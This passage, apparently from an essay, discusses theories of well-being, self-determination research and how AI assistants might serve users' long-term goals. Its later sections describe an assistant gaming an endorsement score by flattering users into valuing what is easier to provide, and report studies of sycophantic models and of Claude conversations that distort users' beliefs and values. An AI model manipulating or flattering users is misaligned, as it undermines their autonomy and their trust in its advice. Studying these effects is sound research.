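The evidence also has more ordinary limitations. The students chose their own goals, so those with self-concordant goals may have differed in other ways, perhaps by being happier or having more supportive parents. The students also rated their own progress, and a cheerful student may rate both her progress and her life generously.

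### Wealth, fame and image

Self-concordance concerns people's reasons for pursuing a goal, whatever the goal is. Deci and Ryan think the content of goals matters too. They call personal growth, close relationships, community involvement and physical health intrinsic aspirations, and money, fame and an appealing image extrinsic ones. They argue that only the intrinsic aspirations reliably satisfy the three needs.

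In *The path taken*, Niemiec, Ryan and Deci (2009) surveyed young Americans one year and two years after they graduated. Of 246 students who agreed to take part, 147 completed both surveys. They rated how important each aspiration was to them, how far they had attained it and how they were feeling. The table gives results from the second survey.

| Aspiration | Average attainment (1 to 7) | Correlation with life satisfaction | Correlation with positive feelings | Correlation with anxiety |
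| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close relationships | 5.47 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −0.27 |
| Personal growth | 4.83 | 0.51 | 0.59 | −0.31 |
| Physical health | 4.81 | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.34 |
| Community involvement | 4.05 | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.30 |
| Appealing image | 3.41 | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.12 |
| Money | 2.30 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Fame | 2.19 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

When Niemiec and colleagues put both kinds of aspiration into one statistical model, attaining intrinsic aspirations strongly predicted well-being (0.77). Attaining extrinsic ones did not predict well-being (0.00) and was associated with more anxiety, physical symptoms and negative feelings (0.38). Graduates who made progress on intrinsic aspirations over the year improved in well-being (0.63), and most of this association disappeared once the model included changes in need satisfaction. Progress on extrinsic aspirations did not predict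 changes in well-being (−0.02), and its association with feeling worse fell just short of statistical significance.

These results don't clearly show that wealth and fame do nothing for people, even people who want them, though they have often been cited as evidence for that. In the table, graduates who felt they had attained some fame or a good image were slightly happier than average. The advantage disappeared only when they were compared with people who had attained equally good relationships, health and so on. The low attainment scores also show that very few of the graduates had become rich or famous, as one would expect two years after college.

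In the model, graduates who had valued the extrinsic aspirations tended to have attained them a year later, and attainment was not associated with well-being in the group as a whole. But the model did not compare people who wanted money with people who didn't. Testing whether money helps those who want it would require comparing newly rich people who had longed to be rich with newly rich people who had never cared about it.

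Even that comparison would not count against a simple desire theory, which does not require a satisfied desire to feel good. The results are more useful to Tiberius, who thinks that a person's values should suit their emotions. If people who become rich typically feel no better for it, someone choosing between money and time with friends has a reason to examine why she values money.

### Causes and constituents of well-being

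Evidence that satisfying a need goes with well-being does not show that satisfying it is part of well-being. Chen and colleagues use vitamins and nutrients as an example to explain what a need is. Vitamin C keeps people healthy, but nobody thinks that a life is better simply for containing more of it. If competence is like a vitamin, it is good for what it brings about, like the dentist in Heathwood's example.

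A hedonist can accept every result in self-determination research and say that autonomy, competence and relatedness are reliable sources of pleasure. To test whether competence is more than that, we could use Heathwood's method and remove competence's usual effects. Two gardeners might be equally cheerful, healthy and satisfied with their lives, though one feels that she is good at gardening and the other has never thought about it. Perhaps the first is slightly better off, but we can't learn this from surveys, because they compare people who differ in how happy or satisfied they are.

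The choice of outcome measure also matters. When psychologists measure well-being by positive feelings, life satisfaction or self-esteem, they use indicators that some philosophers think leave out most of what makes a life go well. If knowledge benefited people without making them feel any different, these surveys wouldn't detect the benefit. So the surveys can't settle which theory of well-being is right, because using them that way would assume part of the answer.

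Some of the measures also overlap. In the second of Chen's surveys, agreeing with "I feel like a failure because of the mistakes I make" counted as a sign of frustrated competence. A depressed person is likely to agree with this because they are depressed. Part of the link between the needs and the outcomes may therefore come from asking people about nearly the same thing twice. It is also uncertain whether the needs cause well-being, because Chen and colleagues questioned people only once, and Niemiec and colleagues say that their own results do not establish the direction of causation. Peters and colleagues cite a larger body of evidence, including a meta-analysis of 184 health studies. In those studies, support for patients' autonomy predicted need satisfaction, which predicted better health outcomes.

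The evidence still matters to philosophers in more modest ways. Lauinger's defense of his hybrid theory depends on the claim that nearly everyone wants the basic goods. Belgian and Chinese students gave high importance to closeness and competence, which supports that claim a little. And nearly all theories of well-being give some weight to happiness, so on those theories a reliable cause of happiness is worth having.

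### Designing technology around the needs

Peters and colleagues apply the three needs to technology design in their METUX model (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience). In this model, the needs link a product's features to its effects on people, so designers can measure how well a product meets the needs and adjust its features. They distinguish six "spheres of experience" because a product can satisfy a need in one part of life and frustrate it in another. The table applies these spheres to a fitness tracker.

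| Sphere | What designers would examine | Suggested measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adoption | Whether people choose the tracker or an employer makes them use it | ACTA |
| Interface | Whether the controls and display are satisfying to use | TENS-Interface |
| Task | Whether counting steps is satisfying | TENS-Task |
| Behavior | Whether people feel more willing and able to exercise | Scales for exercise, and results such as weight |
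| Life | Whether the tracker affects need satisfaction in life overall | TENS-Life and general scales |
| Society | Whether it affects everyone, including people who don't use it | Surveys of a population |

ACTA is a questionnaire about why people take up a technology and how competent they expect to be with it. The three TENS questionnaires cover need satisfaction while using the technology and in life more broadly.

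Separating the spheres helps to identify products that people enjoy using but that do little for them otherwise. Someone may love an exercise app but exercise no more willingly than before. Someone else may master a calendar app but feel overwhelmed when the whole week appears on one screen. Features meant to serve a need can also backfire. Peters and colleagues suggest that a "share" button could make a meditation app worse, because it might encourage people to compare themselves with others. They also don't expect every product to change a life. A superb egg timer may make someone feel more competent as a cook without measurably changing how satisfied they are overall.

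*Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education* found that need satisfaction at the interface and task levels predicted students' engagement, learning and well-being. This is encouraging, but the model relies on feelings, which limits what designers can learn from it. Peters and colleagues argue that the needs are safe targets because nobody can feel too competent. That seems wrong, because a student whose practice scores rise with an AI that gives answers, and whose exam scores then fall, could well feel more competent than they are. That feeling would improve the AI's results on a questionnaire given during practice. Designers might discover the problem by asking about the behavior sphere, but only if they also gave students an exam.

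### Generative AI and motivation

Students' own reports about generative AI are mostly positive. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence on academic development of Chinese students* (2026) surveyed students in the humanities and social sciences, and 65% said it had increased their motivation for active learning, 22% reported almost no change, and 13% said their motivation had fallen. *Generative AI an academic equalizer?* cites reviews and meta-analyses that also find positive effects on motivation in higher education. However, *Designing Needs- and Attention-Aware AI Learning Tools for Engineering Education* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from courses in which a teacher or researcher guided how students used the AI.

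Students who felt that the AI had taken over fared worse. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reports that software engineering students described their AI-assisted work as empty and hollow. The researchers considered several psychological theories and thought that self-determination theory explained this best, because the students had lost both autonomy and competence. Some felt so overwhelmed that relying on AI hardly seemed like a choice, and one said, "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did." They finished the work but did not feel that it was theirs. Raz and Raibley would both expect such success to benefit them less.

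*Conceptualising Reflective Use* (2026) suggests why the same AI tool can have opposite effects. People feel more competent when AI seems to extend their abilities and less competent when it seems to replace them. AI can also support autonomy by giving people more room to act, or reduce it by fixing their options in advance.

Research on work has similar findings. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* compared ways of dividing creative work between people and AI. Several arrangements saved time, but giving people a passive part in the early creative stage could lower their satisfaction and the quality of the work. Better writers sometimes suffered more from being left out. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Usage on Affective Work Well-Being* cites studies in which employees found work with AI more satisfying and meaningful when they took part in decisions and remained accountable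 for the results. Amir might therefore get more out of his wedding speech by writing the first draft himself and asking the AI to edit it than by editing the AI's draft, even if both took an hour.

According to *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), students in courses that use AI report greater autonomy and competence, but much smaller gains in relatedness. This may be because people want to know that someone has paid attention to their work. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) considers what might happen if a teacher presented an AI's comments as a person's. Students who believed this might feel that somebody valued their efforts, and might work harder. But students who realized an AI had written them could end up less motivated than if the teacher had said so from the start.

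## Turning the theories into rules for AI assistants

A theory of well-being explains what benefits a person. A designer who knew which theory was true would still need a decision rule for an AI assistant that accounts for how little the assistant may know about that person and how little control it has over the result.

Suppose Hanna told her assistant in January that she wants to learn the cello, and has since rented one. At about nine every evening, she asks the assistant for light entertainment, such as a quiz about 1980s films. Using invented numbers, say a quiz is worth 3 to her and an hour of practice would be worth 8, so practicing would be better for her by 5. The assistant can only suggest practicing, and the annoyance of the suggestion makes her worse off by 1 whether or not she takes it up. The suggestion is therefore worth making only if it has more than a one in five chance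 of getting her to practice. If she is usually worn out by nine and the chance is one in twenty, the assistant should write the quiz and not mention the cello, even though practicing would have been better for her.

A rule can also be justified by something other than benefit. Pragmatic subjectivists, for instance, want officials to respect people's own views of their good, whichever theory of well-being is true. Similarly, someone could accept an objective list theory but not want a company's software to act on it.

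### Five rules for Hanna's evening

Each of the main theories suggests a simple rule if we assume that an assistant should promote whatever the theory counts as a benefit.

The simplest desire theory suggests the request rule, under which the assistant does what the user asks. An objective-list theory suggests the list rule, under which the assistant promotes the same fixed list of goods for every user. Joint-necessity theories suggest the endorsed-list rule, under which the assistant promotes a listed good only if the user endorses it. Adams and Kagan require enjoyment rather than endorsement, but it is easier for an assistant to ask Hanna whether she thinks playing is worthwhile than to predict whether she will enjoy it.

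A permissive hybrid theory suggests the goods-and-tastes rule, under which the assistant promotes goods the user endorses and also caters to her harmless tastes. This rule is narrower than Wall and Sobel's theory, which also counts goods that a person doesn't care about. Tiberius's theory suggests the values rule, under which the assistant helps the user succeed by the standards of her values.

The table compares the rules in four situations. It assumes that making music is on the list, and that film trivia and counting grass are not.

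| Situation | Request rule | List rule | Endorsed-list rule | Goods-and-tastes rule | Values rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On Saturday, Hanna asks why her bow squeaks | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| On Tuesday, she asks for a film quiz | Quiz | Cello | Cello | Depends on the weights | Depends on what her evenings are for |
| She has given up the cello and asks for a quiz | Quiz | Cello | No guidance | Quiz | Quiz, if she values relaxing |
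| A man devoted to counting grass asks for a map of lawns | Map | Something better | No guidance | Map | Map |

All five rules lead to the same response when a user asks for help with something that is both worthwhile and important to her. They lead to different responses on Tuesday because Hanna asks for something other than what she said she wanted to do with her time.

The request rule needs the least information, since the assistant only has to understand tonight's message. But it gives no weight to Hanna's remark in January, because she was telling the assistant about herself, not asking it to do anything.

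The list rule also requires little knowledge of Hanna, but a great deal of knowledge about what is good. If the list includes pleasure, the quiz has some value too, and the assistant needs to know how much pleasure is worth an hour of music. The rule does worst in the third row of the table, where the assistant keeps recommending an instrument that Hanna no longer cares about.

Under the endorsed-list rule, the assistant stops recommending the cello once she gives it up. It must therefore know whether she still means what she said in January, and whether she meant that playing is worthwhile or only that she liked the idea. The rule's weakness is that it gives the assistant no reason to write a film quiz for anyone. Adams finds some excellence in a good meal and might find some in a good joke, but this would be a strange way to justify writing one.

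The goods-and-tastes rule avoids that result by counting the quiz as well as the cello. The assistant then has to know how much each matters, which was also the difficulty in choosing between Madonna and Miles Davis for a friend. It must also tell which tastes are harmless, since the quiz may harm Hanna if it keeps her up until two in the morning.

The values rule requires no list, but an assistant needs to know more about Hanna to follow it than to follow the other rules. If learning the cello means joining an orchestra, she needs to practice on most days. If it means playing one carol for her mother at Christmas, half an hour on Sundays may be enough, and the quizzes don't keep her from anything that matters. She might also be doing the quizzes with her teenage son, in which case they could be among the most valuable things she does each week. The values rule is the best one for her because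 it allows for all these possibilities, but an assistant that has seen only her messages can't tell which of them is true.

### Endorsement in developers' documents

Two large AI developers have published long descriptions of how their assistants should treat users' goals. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models. They ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind those desires, the user's right to make decisions within their own life, and their long-term flourishing.

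The document applies its endorsement test to dependence on Claude: "Acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection." A user who asks Claude for code, for example, may have no wish to learn how to write it. The situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence isn't in their interest.

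This test differs from Dworkin's constraint in two ways. It applies only to reliance on an assistant, rather than to everything that might make a life go better, and it depends on what people *would* endorse, even if they haven't endorsed anything yet. The clause about what Claude can infer adds a consideration separate from endorsement, because a person might reflect carefully and still approve of a dependence that is bad for them.

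The wording doesn't quite fit Hanna's case. If she asked Claude to work out all the fingerings for a piece she is learning, the test would apply directly, since she has said she wants to learn. But when she asks for a quiz, she isn't relying on Claude to do something she hopes to do herself. The worry is that the quizzes take up time she would need for practice. Askell and colleagues address this more generally by asking Claude not to foster excessive engagement, and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. A friend who knew she was learning the cello might well ask how it was going, but probably not every night.

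They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and against imposing its own idea of what is good for them. Instead, Claude can draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a positive presence in someone's life. For example, people often regard flattery and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and moralizing as disrespectful. This list is mostly of ways to treat people, which makes it less intrusive than a list of goods to promote, since Claude can avoid flattering Hanna without deciding whether music is better than film trivia.

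The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* relies more on presumptions about users. Without evidence to the contrary, the assistant should assume that people have "a weak preference towards self-actualization" and care a little about kindness, truth and how well humanity does. This presumption must never override the instructions the assistant has to follow. The assistant should consider how to help users achieve their long-term goals, but must not pursue goals that their instructions neither state nor imply. If a user is having trouble with a colleague, for instance, the assistant can suggest what to say but must not message the colleague itself. It may also push back when a request seems against the user's interests, as long as it respects the user's final decision.

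On this approach, the assistant would write Hanna's film quiz and could mention the cello, but it could not book her a lesson. It also could not secretly fill the quiz with questions about cellists to try to revive her interest, because OpenAI forbids covertly pursuing goals that shape an answer without the user's consent.

The approach is less helpful to someone who wants to bind herself in advance. Suppose Hanna had told the assistant in January not to give her quizzes on weeknights until she had practiced. Under OpenAI's rules, a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same person if the two conflict. On a literal reading, Tuesday's request for a quiz would cancel the instruction she gave to protect herself from such requests. The assistant could remind her of what she said in January, which would at least make her choose between the two.

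OpenAI explains its caution in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). If it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions on a very large scale. Yet OpenAI also promises to optimize its models' answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". To keep this promise, somebody has to decide when time on the site benefits people. Hanna's twenty minutes a night would count as beneficial under the request rule but as wasted under the endorsed-list rule.

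### Consented guidance and technocratic imposition

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), researchers from several universities and AI companies, argue that AI developers have concentrated on preventing harm and should also build systems that support human flourishing, including assistants that do more to help people toward their long-term goals. They point out that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding, so a system trained to satisfy preferences can leave its users worse off.

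Laukkonen and colleagues recognize that this proposal could easily become paternalistic, and they distinguish consented guidance from technocratic imposition. Users consent to guidance when they give a system permission to help them live up to their own higher-order goals. Guidance becomes an imposition when someone else defines those goals or enforces them on the users' behalf. Some people may want an assistant that only follows instructions, and others may want one that supports their long-term development. Laukkonen and colleagues think that users and their communities should choose.

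In effect, they would let Hanna choose among the five rules. This is attractive because nobody has to settle which theory of well-being is true before giving her a useful assistant. It also makes clear that she has told the assistant about a goal without authorizing it to steer her toward that goal. Many people who want to learn an instrument would hate to have a machine supervise their practice. If the assistant treated every stated ambition as permission to interfere, users would soon stop telling it their ambitions.

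Laukkonen and colleagues are not always as careful about this difference. They say models should, when needed, resist short-term preferences that conflict with users' stated long-term goals. They also suggest that an assistant's memory could give reflective values priority over impulsive requests. That would be reasonable if Hanna had asked for it, as she does in the version where she rules out quizzes before practice. Without such a request, an assistant that resisted her preferences would be enforcing a goal on her, even though the goal is her own.

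Their comparison with a lawyer or a doctor suggests a better arrangement. Clients hire professionals partly for their judgment but still make the final choice. They also hire each professional for a particular purpose, so a tax lawyer who advised a client about exercise would be exceeding their role. Hanna could similarly ask for guidance about music but not about the rest of her evening.

Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories of well-being, based on happiness, desires, objective goods and the exercise of human capacities. They recommend drawing on all four instead of choosing one. This works when the theories agree, as they do about Hanna's squeaking bow. But they conflict about Tuesday evening, so a designer who accepts all of them still needs a way to decide.

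### The Flourishing AI Benchmark

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark, or standard test for comparing AI models, that resembles the list rule. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, developed under the direction of the technology company Gloo, scores models on seven dimensions: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith.

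Most of the list comes from the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele. He chose the first five dimensions because nearly everyone wants them and people value them for their own sake. He included financial stability in a longer measure because it may help people keep the other goods. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research that people active in a church tend to flourish more. VanderWeele had regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing rather than a component of it, so the list includes means to well-being as well as parts of it.

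The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters have a correct answer, and many of these come from existing tests in subjects such as nutrition, philosophy and world religions. The others ask for advice about realistic situations. Language models acting as experts judge the advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is actionable. They also score an answer on any other dimension they consider relevant. For example, advice about retirement savings that recommends talking to one's family can earn a score for relationships.

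Each dimension therefore has three scores, for correct answers, for advice on that dimension, and for relevant advice given in answer to other questions. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product. OpenAI's o3 scored 74, 43 and 25 on faith, for a combined score of 43. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimension scores, so a low score on one dimension pulls it down more than it would an ordinary average.

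Hilliard and colleagues tested 28 models, all now old. The best, o3, scored 72 out of 100, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 68 and Grok 3 with 67. None reached the target of 90 for strong alignment with flourishing, a number they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

| Dimension | Average of 28 models | o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finances | 81 | 88 |
| Health | 72 | 83 |
| Relationships | 67 | 79 |
| Happiness | 65 | 68 |
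| Character | 58 | 87 |
| Meaning | 56 | 66 |
| Faith | 35 | 43 |

The choice of dimensions considerably affects the score. Without the faith dimension, o3's overall score would be about 78. Someone who thinks religion is central to a good life will see the lower score as a sign of a real fault in the model. An atheist such as Ines, who would rather play chess than worship, will think it mostly reflects who wrote the list, but the same seven dimensions apply to both of them.

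The scores for advice may also be unreliable. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, answered only 23% of the health questions correctly, about what it would get by guessing. Yet its health advice scored 88, compared with 79 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered 70% correctly. Perhaps the judges rewarded a helpful manner more than sound content. The geometric mean limits the effect of high advice scores, since the small model's overall health score was only 54.

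The benchmark rates an assistant's answers but doesn't measure what happens to the people who receive them. Laukkonen and colleagues want researchers to follow users over time instead, to see whether an assistant helps them develop or makes them dependent. As an earlier sign of success, they suggest checking whether it helps people finish a task while building the skills to do it alone. This would be a good test of a cello tutor but a poor test of an assistant that writes film quizzes for Hanna, because she doesn't want to write her own.

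### Lists that users write

Many people will object to any rule that uses a list because somebody has to write the list. The endorsed-list rule reduces this problem, since the assistant can't promote faith to Ines unless she endorses it. But a user whose main interest is missing from the list still gets no help with it. This is most likely to happen to people whose way of life is unfamiliar to the developer.

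Users could write their own lists. Hanna's might consist of the cello, her son and getting enough sleep. This answers the objection, but the man who loves counting grass would put that on his list. If the assistant accepts whatever users write, the endorsed-list rule becomes the values rule, which has no independent check on whether a goal is worthwhile. Kagan would regard this as a serious loss in a theory of well-being. It matters much less in an assistant, because helping someone count grass does little damage, and a developer that tried to screen out worthless hobbies would make mistakes.

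Alternatively, developers could write the list and let users change it. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which are fixed, from defaults, which the assistant follows until a user or developer asks for something else. Hints in the conversation are enough to override some defaults, while others require an explicit instruction. If the assistant mentioned users' long-term goals now and then by default, and Hanna could turn this off with a sentence, she would get most of the benefit of a reminder with little of the intrusion.

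Changeable defaults are a good answer only if people know they can change them and can do so easily. Users also can't override every rule. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company has told a math tutor to give only hints, and the tutor is supposed to keep doing so even when a student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. If Hanna used a music school's app, the school could similarly make it refuse to write film quizzes. This would be fair if she had chosen the app for that reason, but her consent would come from choosing the app, and she could withdraw it only by using something else.

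### Users with no settled view

An endorsement test gives little guidance about someone who hasn't yet formed a view. Before January, Hanna may never have thought about music. An assistant that promoted only what she already endorsed would never have mentioned it, although she might have loved to play. This situation is especially common among teenagers, who are still finding out what they care about. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17, on the grounds that their developmental needs differ from those of adults.

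A rule based on what people would endorse on reflection can apply to someone who has not yet formed an opinion, but the assistant then has to guess the result of reflection that never took place. Its guess may reproduce the developer's list or the average user's opinions. OpenAI's presumption of a weak preference for self-actualization has the same drawback, although it is more modest because any evidence about the actual person can override it.

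A safer course is to offer things without assuming that the user will come to value them. If Hanna asks for something new to do in the evenings, the assistant can include a beginners' music class among its suggestions. If she tries it, her reaction will be better evidence of whether she likes it than the assistant's guess. But an assistant that suggests things often enough may cause the endorsement it then relies on.

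Asking people directly is more reliable than guessing, but it takes time and can be unpleasant. Asking Hanna at nine in the evening whether she would rather be practicing may sound like a reproach. OpenAI wants assistants to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, and often to state an assumption that the user can correct. It also warns that people who have to confirm every trivial step may start confirming everything automatically. An automatic answer from Hanna would be no better evidence of endorsement than silence.

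This difficulty is manageable, because an assistant that remembers past conversations doesn't have to ask every time. It could ask in January whether she would like any help keeping up with the cello. If the question causes her 1 unit of annoyance, that is small compared with the benefit of having her answer as guidance for the next hundred evenings. The assistant would need to ask again only if something changed, such as her returning the rented instrument.

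### When endorsement is not enough

The hardest cases for an endorsement test are when people endorse something that will seriously harm them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The user endorses the trip wholeheartedly, but OpenAI wants the assistant to encourage rest and a conversation with a professional or someone they trust, rather than start by looking up flights.

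An appeal to reflection explains this case fairly well, since the user might see the plan differently after some sleep. The appeal may fail for a person whose wish to harm themselves survives careful thought. OpenAI therefore has a rule against encouraging or enabling self-harm that no user can switch off, whatever they endorse. Any of the five rules could operate within a limit like this. The goods-and-tastes rule already needs one, because it covers only harmless tastes.

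The objection to lists applies less to this limit, although someone has to write it too, because people agree much more about what ruins a life than about what makes one excellent. Laukkonen and colleagues note that it is easier to say what models should not do than to define flourishing. A ban on encouraging self-harm also leaves users free to pursue nearly any life they might value, whereas a list of goods to promote favors some of those lives over others. The limit is hardest to defend when the harm is moderate and the person knows about it.

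Suppose Hanna does take up the cello seriously and wants a plan for practicing four hours a day before a concert in June, although her wrist has begun to hurt. A fixed rule that stopped her would be too strict, but an assistant that considered only what she endorses would write the plan without comment. The assistant should tell her that she risks an injury that could keep her from playing at all, and suggest that she see a doctor or cut the hours. If she still wants to play in June, it can help her plan shorter sessions with rest days, and she can decide whether to follow the plan.

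## Whether an AI system can tell real endorsement from endorsement it produced

An assistant that is guided by what Hanna endorses can also change what she endorses. Suppose a developer scores the assistant by how many endorsed goods it helps people obtain. The assistant can raise its score by helping Hanna with the cello, which she already values, or by persuading her to value something easier to provide, such as a daily vocabulary lesson. Persuading her might take only a few compliments. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training on the score strengthens whatever behavior raises it.

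The endorsed-list rule gives some protection, because the assistant gains nothing by making Hanna devoted to film quizzes, which are not on the list. The values rule has no such limit, so it faces Raibley's problem of the drug that makes people value their next dose. But even the endorsed-list rule would reward the assistant for talking Hanna into the vocabulary lessons, since vocabulary is a kind of knowledge and knowledge is on the list. This is why Dworkin required endorsement to be genuine, and a developer's test of what users would endorse needs the same condition.

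Waiting for a later verdict does not solve the problem. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement as the degree to which a person supports what happened when they look back on it:

J_refl(τ) = D_refl(τ; θ_T)

Here τ is the course of events and θ_T is the person's preferences at the time of evaluation, T. The definition suits the piano pupil who hated her lessons and is now glad she had them. But an assistant that has been talking to someone for a year has helped shape θ_T, and it can score well either by serving those preferences or by changing them.

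Assistants do have this kind of influence. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked to an AI for twenty minutes and later said they had followed its advice on health, careers and relationships.

### Four signals of endorsement

A developer could look for endorsement in what people keep using, how they rate an answer right away, how they judge it later, and what they say they want when asked to think about it.

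Continued use is the easiest sign of endorsement to record, but people can keep wanting something that they like less and less. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person a version of the model, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. On a 100-point scale, people found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones at the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet people became sadder about conversations ending over the month, especially with the warmer versions, which also left them more inclined to seek AI companionship.

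Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and another 45% as both wanting and liking it more. A record of how often people opened the app could look the same for both groups. The classification is rough, since "wanting" here means feeling sad when conversations ended, which people also feel with friends. But a month of conversations with warmer versions of the AI did not detectably improve emotional or social health.

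Immediate ratings come closer to approval, but people give them before acting on an answer or checking it, and they rate only what they happened to see. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares people's stated priorities with what they reward in 21 models, notes that concrete feedback reflects the particular responses and tasks people encountered. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a fluent essay plan may never have seen the question that would have led them to a better plan.

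Considered statements avoid some of this, though many are less considered than they sound. The PRISM survey asked people to describe in two to five sentences how an AI should behave, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) treats the answers as "top of mind" preferences. People can also be wrong about what moves them. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The best predictor was the effort a task required (a correlation of 0.597), which they ranked slightly below urgency. This counts against using such statements to predict behavior, but less against using them as evidence of endorsement, because people can choose things they don't endorse. Petra, for example, plays slot machines every evening but is right when she says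 she would rather finish her thesis.

Later judgments can take account of what happened after a conversation. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate an AI conversation, then prompts them again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their trust rating for 40 conversations, lowering it for 32. One participant had relied on ChatGPT when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

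The study is small, and most of its conversations were about homework. Of the five ratings tested, only trust changed significantly, and p = 0.045 is weak evidence with that many tests. The method also works best when something outside the conversation corrects the user, as the colleague did about the policy, but Hanna will get no similar correction if she has come to value the wrong thing.

### Signs of lost authenticity in conversations with Claude

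In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain then worked at Anthropic. On the paper's definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic to their values, or their actions are misaligned with those values. Values here are deep principles that guide a person across many situations and that each person has to discover for themselves.

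Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. If talking to an AI pressures her, without her realizing it, into putting economic needs above a forest she cares about, her value judgment is inauthentic. If she still wants to protect the forest but submits an AI-drafted public comment that doesn't reflect her position, her action is misaligned.

A transcript seldom reveals a person's deepest values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for users handing moral questions to the AI, in the case of value judgments, and delegating decisions that depend on their values, in the case of actions. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential in the rest from none to severe. The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such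 as regret.

| Type | Severe potential | Signs that it had occurred |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Inauthentic value judgments | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Misaligned actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

These rates are low but vary widely by subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

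The "none found" result is less reassuring than it looks, because the method detects an inauthentic value judgment only if the user recognizes it and says so in the same conversation. Some users sent partners or relatives messages the AI had drafted, then came back and disowned them, writing things like "it wasn't me". But the more fully a user has adopted the AI's view of what matters, the less they have to regret, and the less likely the method is to detect that the AI produced their endorsement.

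Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average only when there were signs that users had made an inauthentic judgment or taken a misaligned action, and those signs often included regret. Ratings therefore seem to reveal the problem mostly after users have noticed it themselves.

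These figures do not show that people prefer to lose their independence. The same users might have rated a different answer even higher, and people who rate conversations may be unusual. Some may also endorse deferring to an adviser, like the teenager who follows her father's advice because she trusts him. Still, developers use human ratings to train preference models, which score possible answers during an assistant's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts, using it to choose among up to 32 answers to each. This did not much change how common disempowering answers were, so the preference model did not correct the problem.

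### How people rate flattery

Experiments can show whether an AI's behavior causes the approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much (*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, 2026). They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

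They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict like those on the forum and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right rose by 43% and 62% and willingness to repair the relationship fell by 21% and 28%.

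People also thought better of the AI that had this effect on them. In the live chats, they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Participants often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". This matters for any test based on people's judgments instead of their feelings, because these people sincerely judged the advice to be good. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of the reply but did not reduce its influence.

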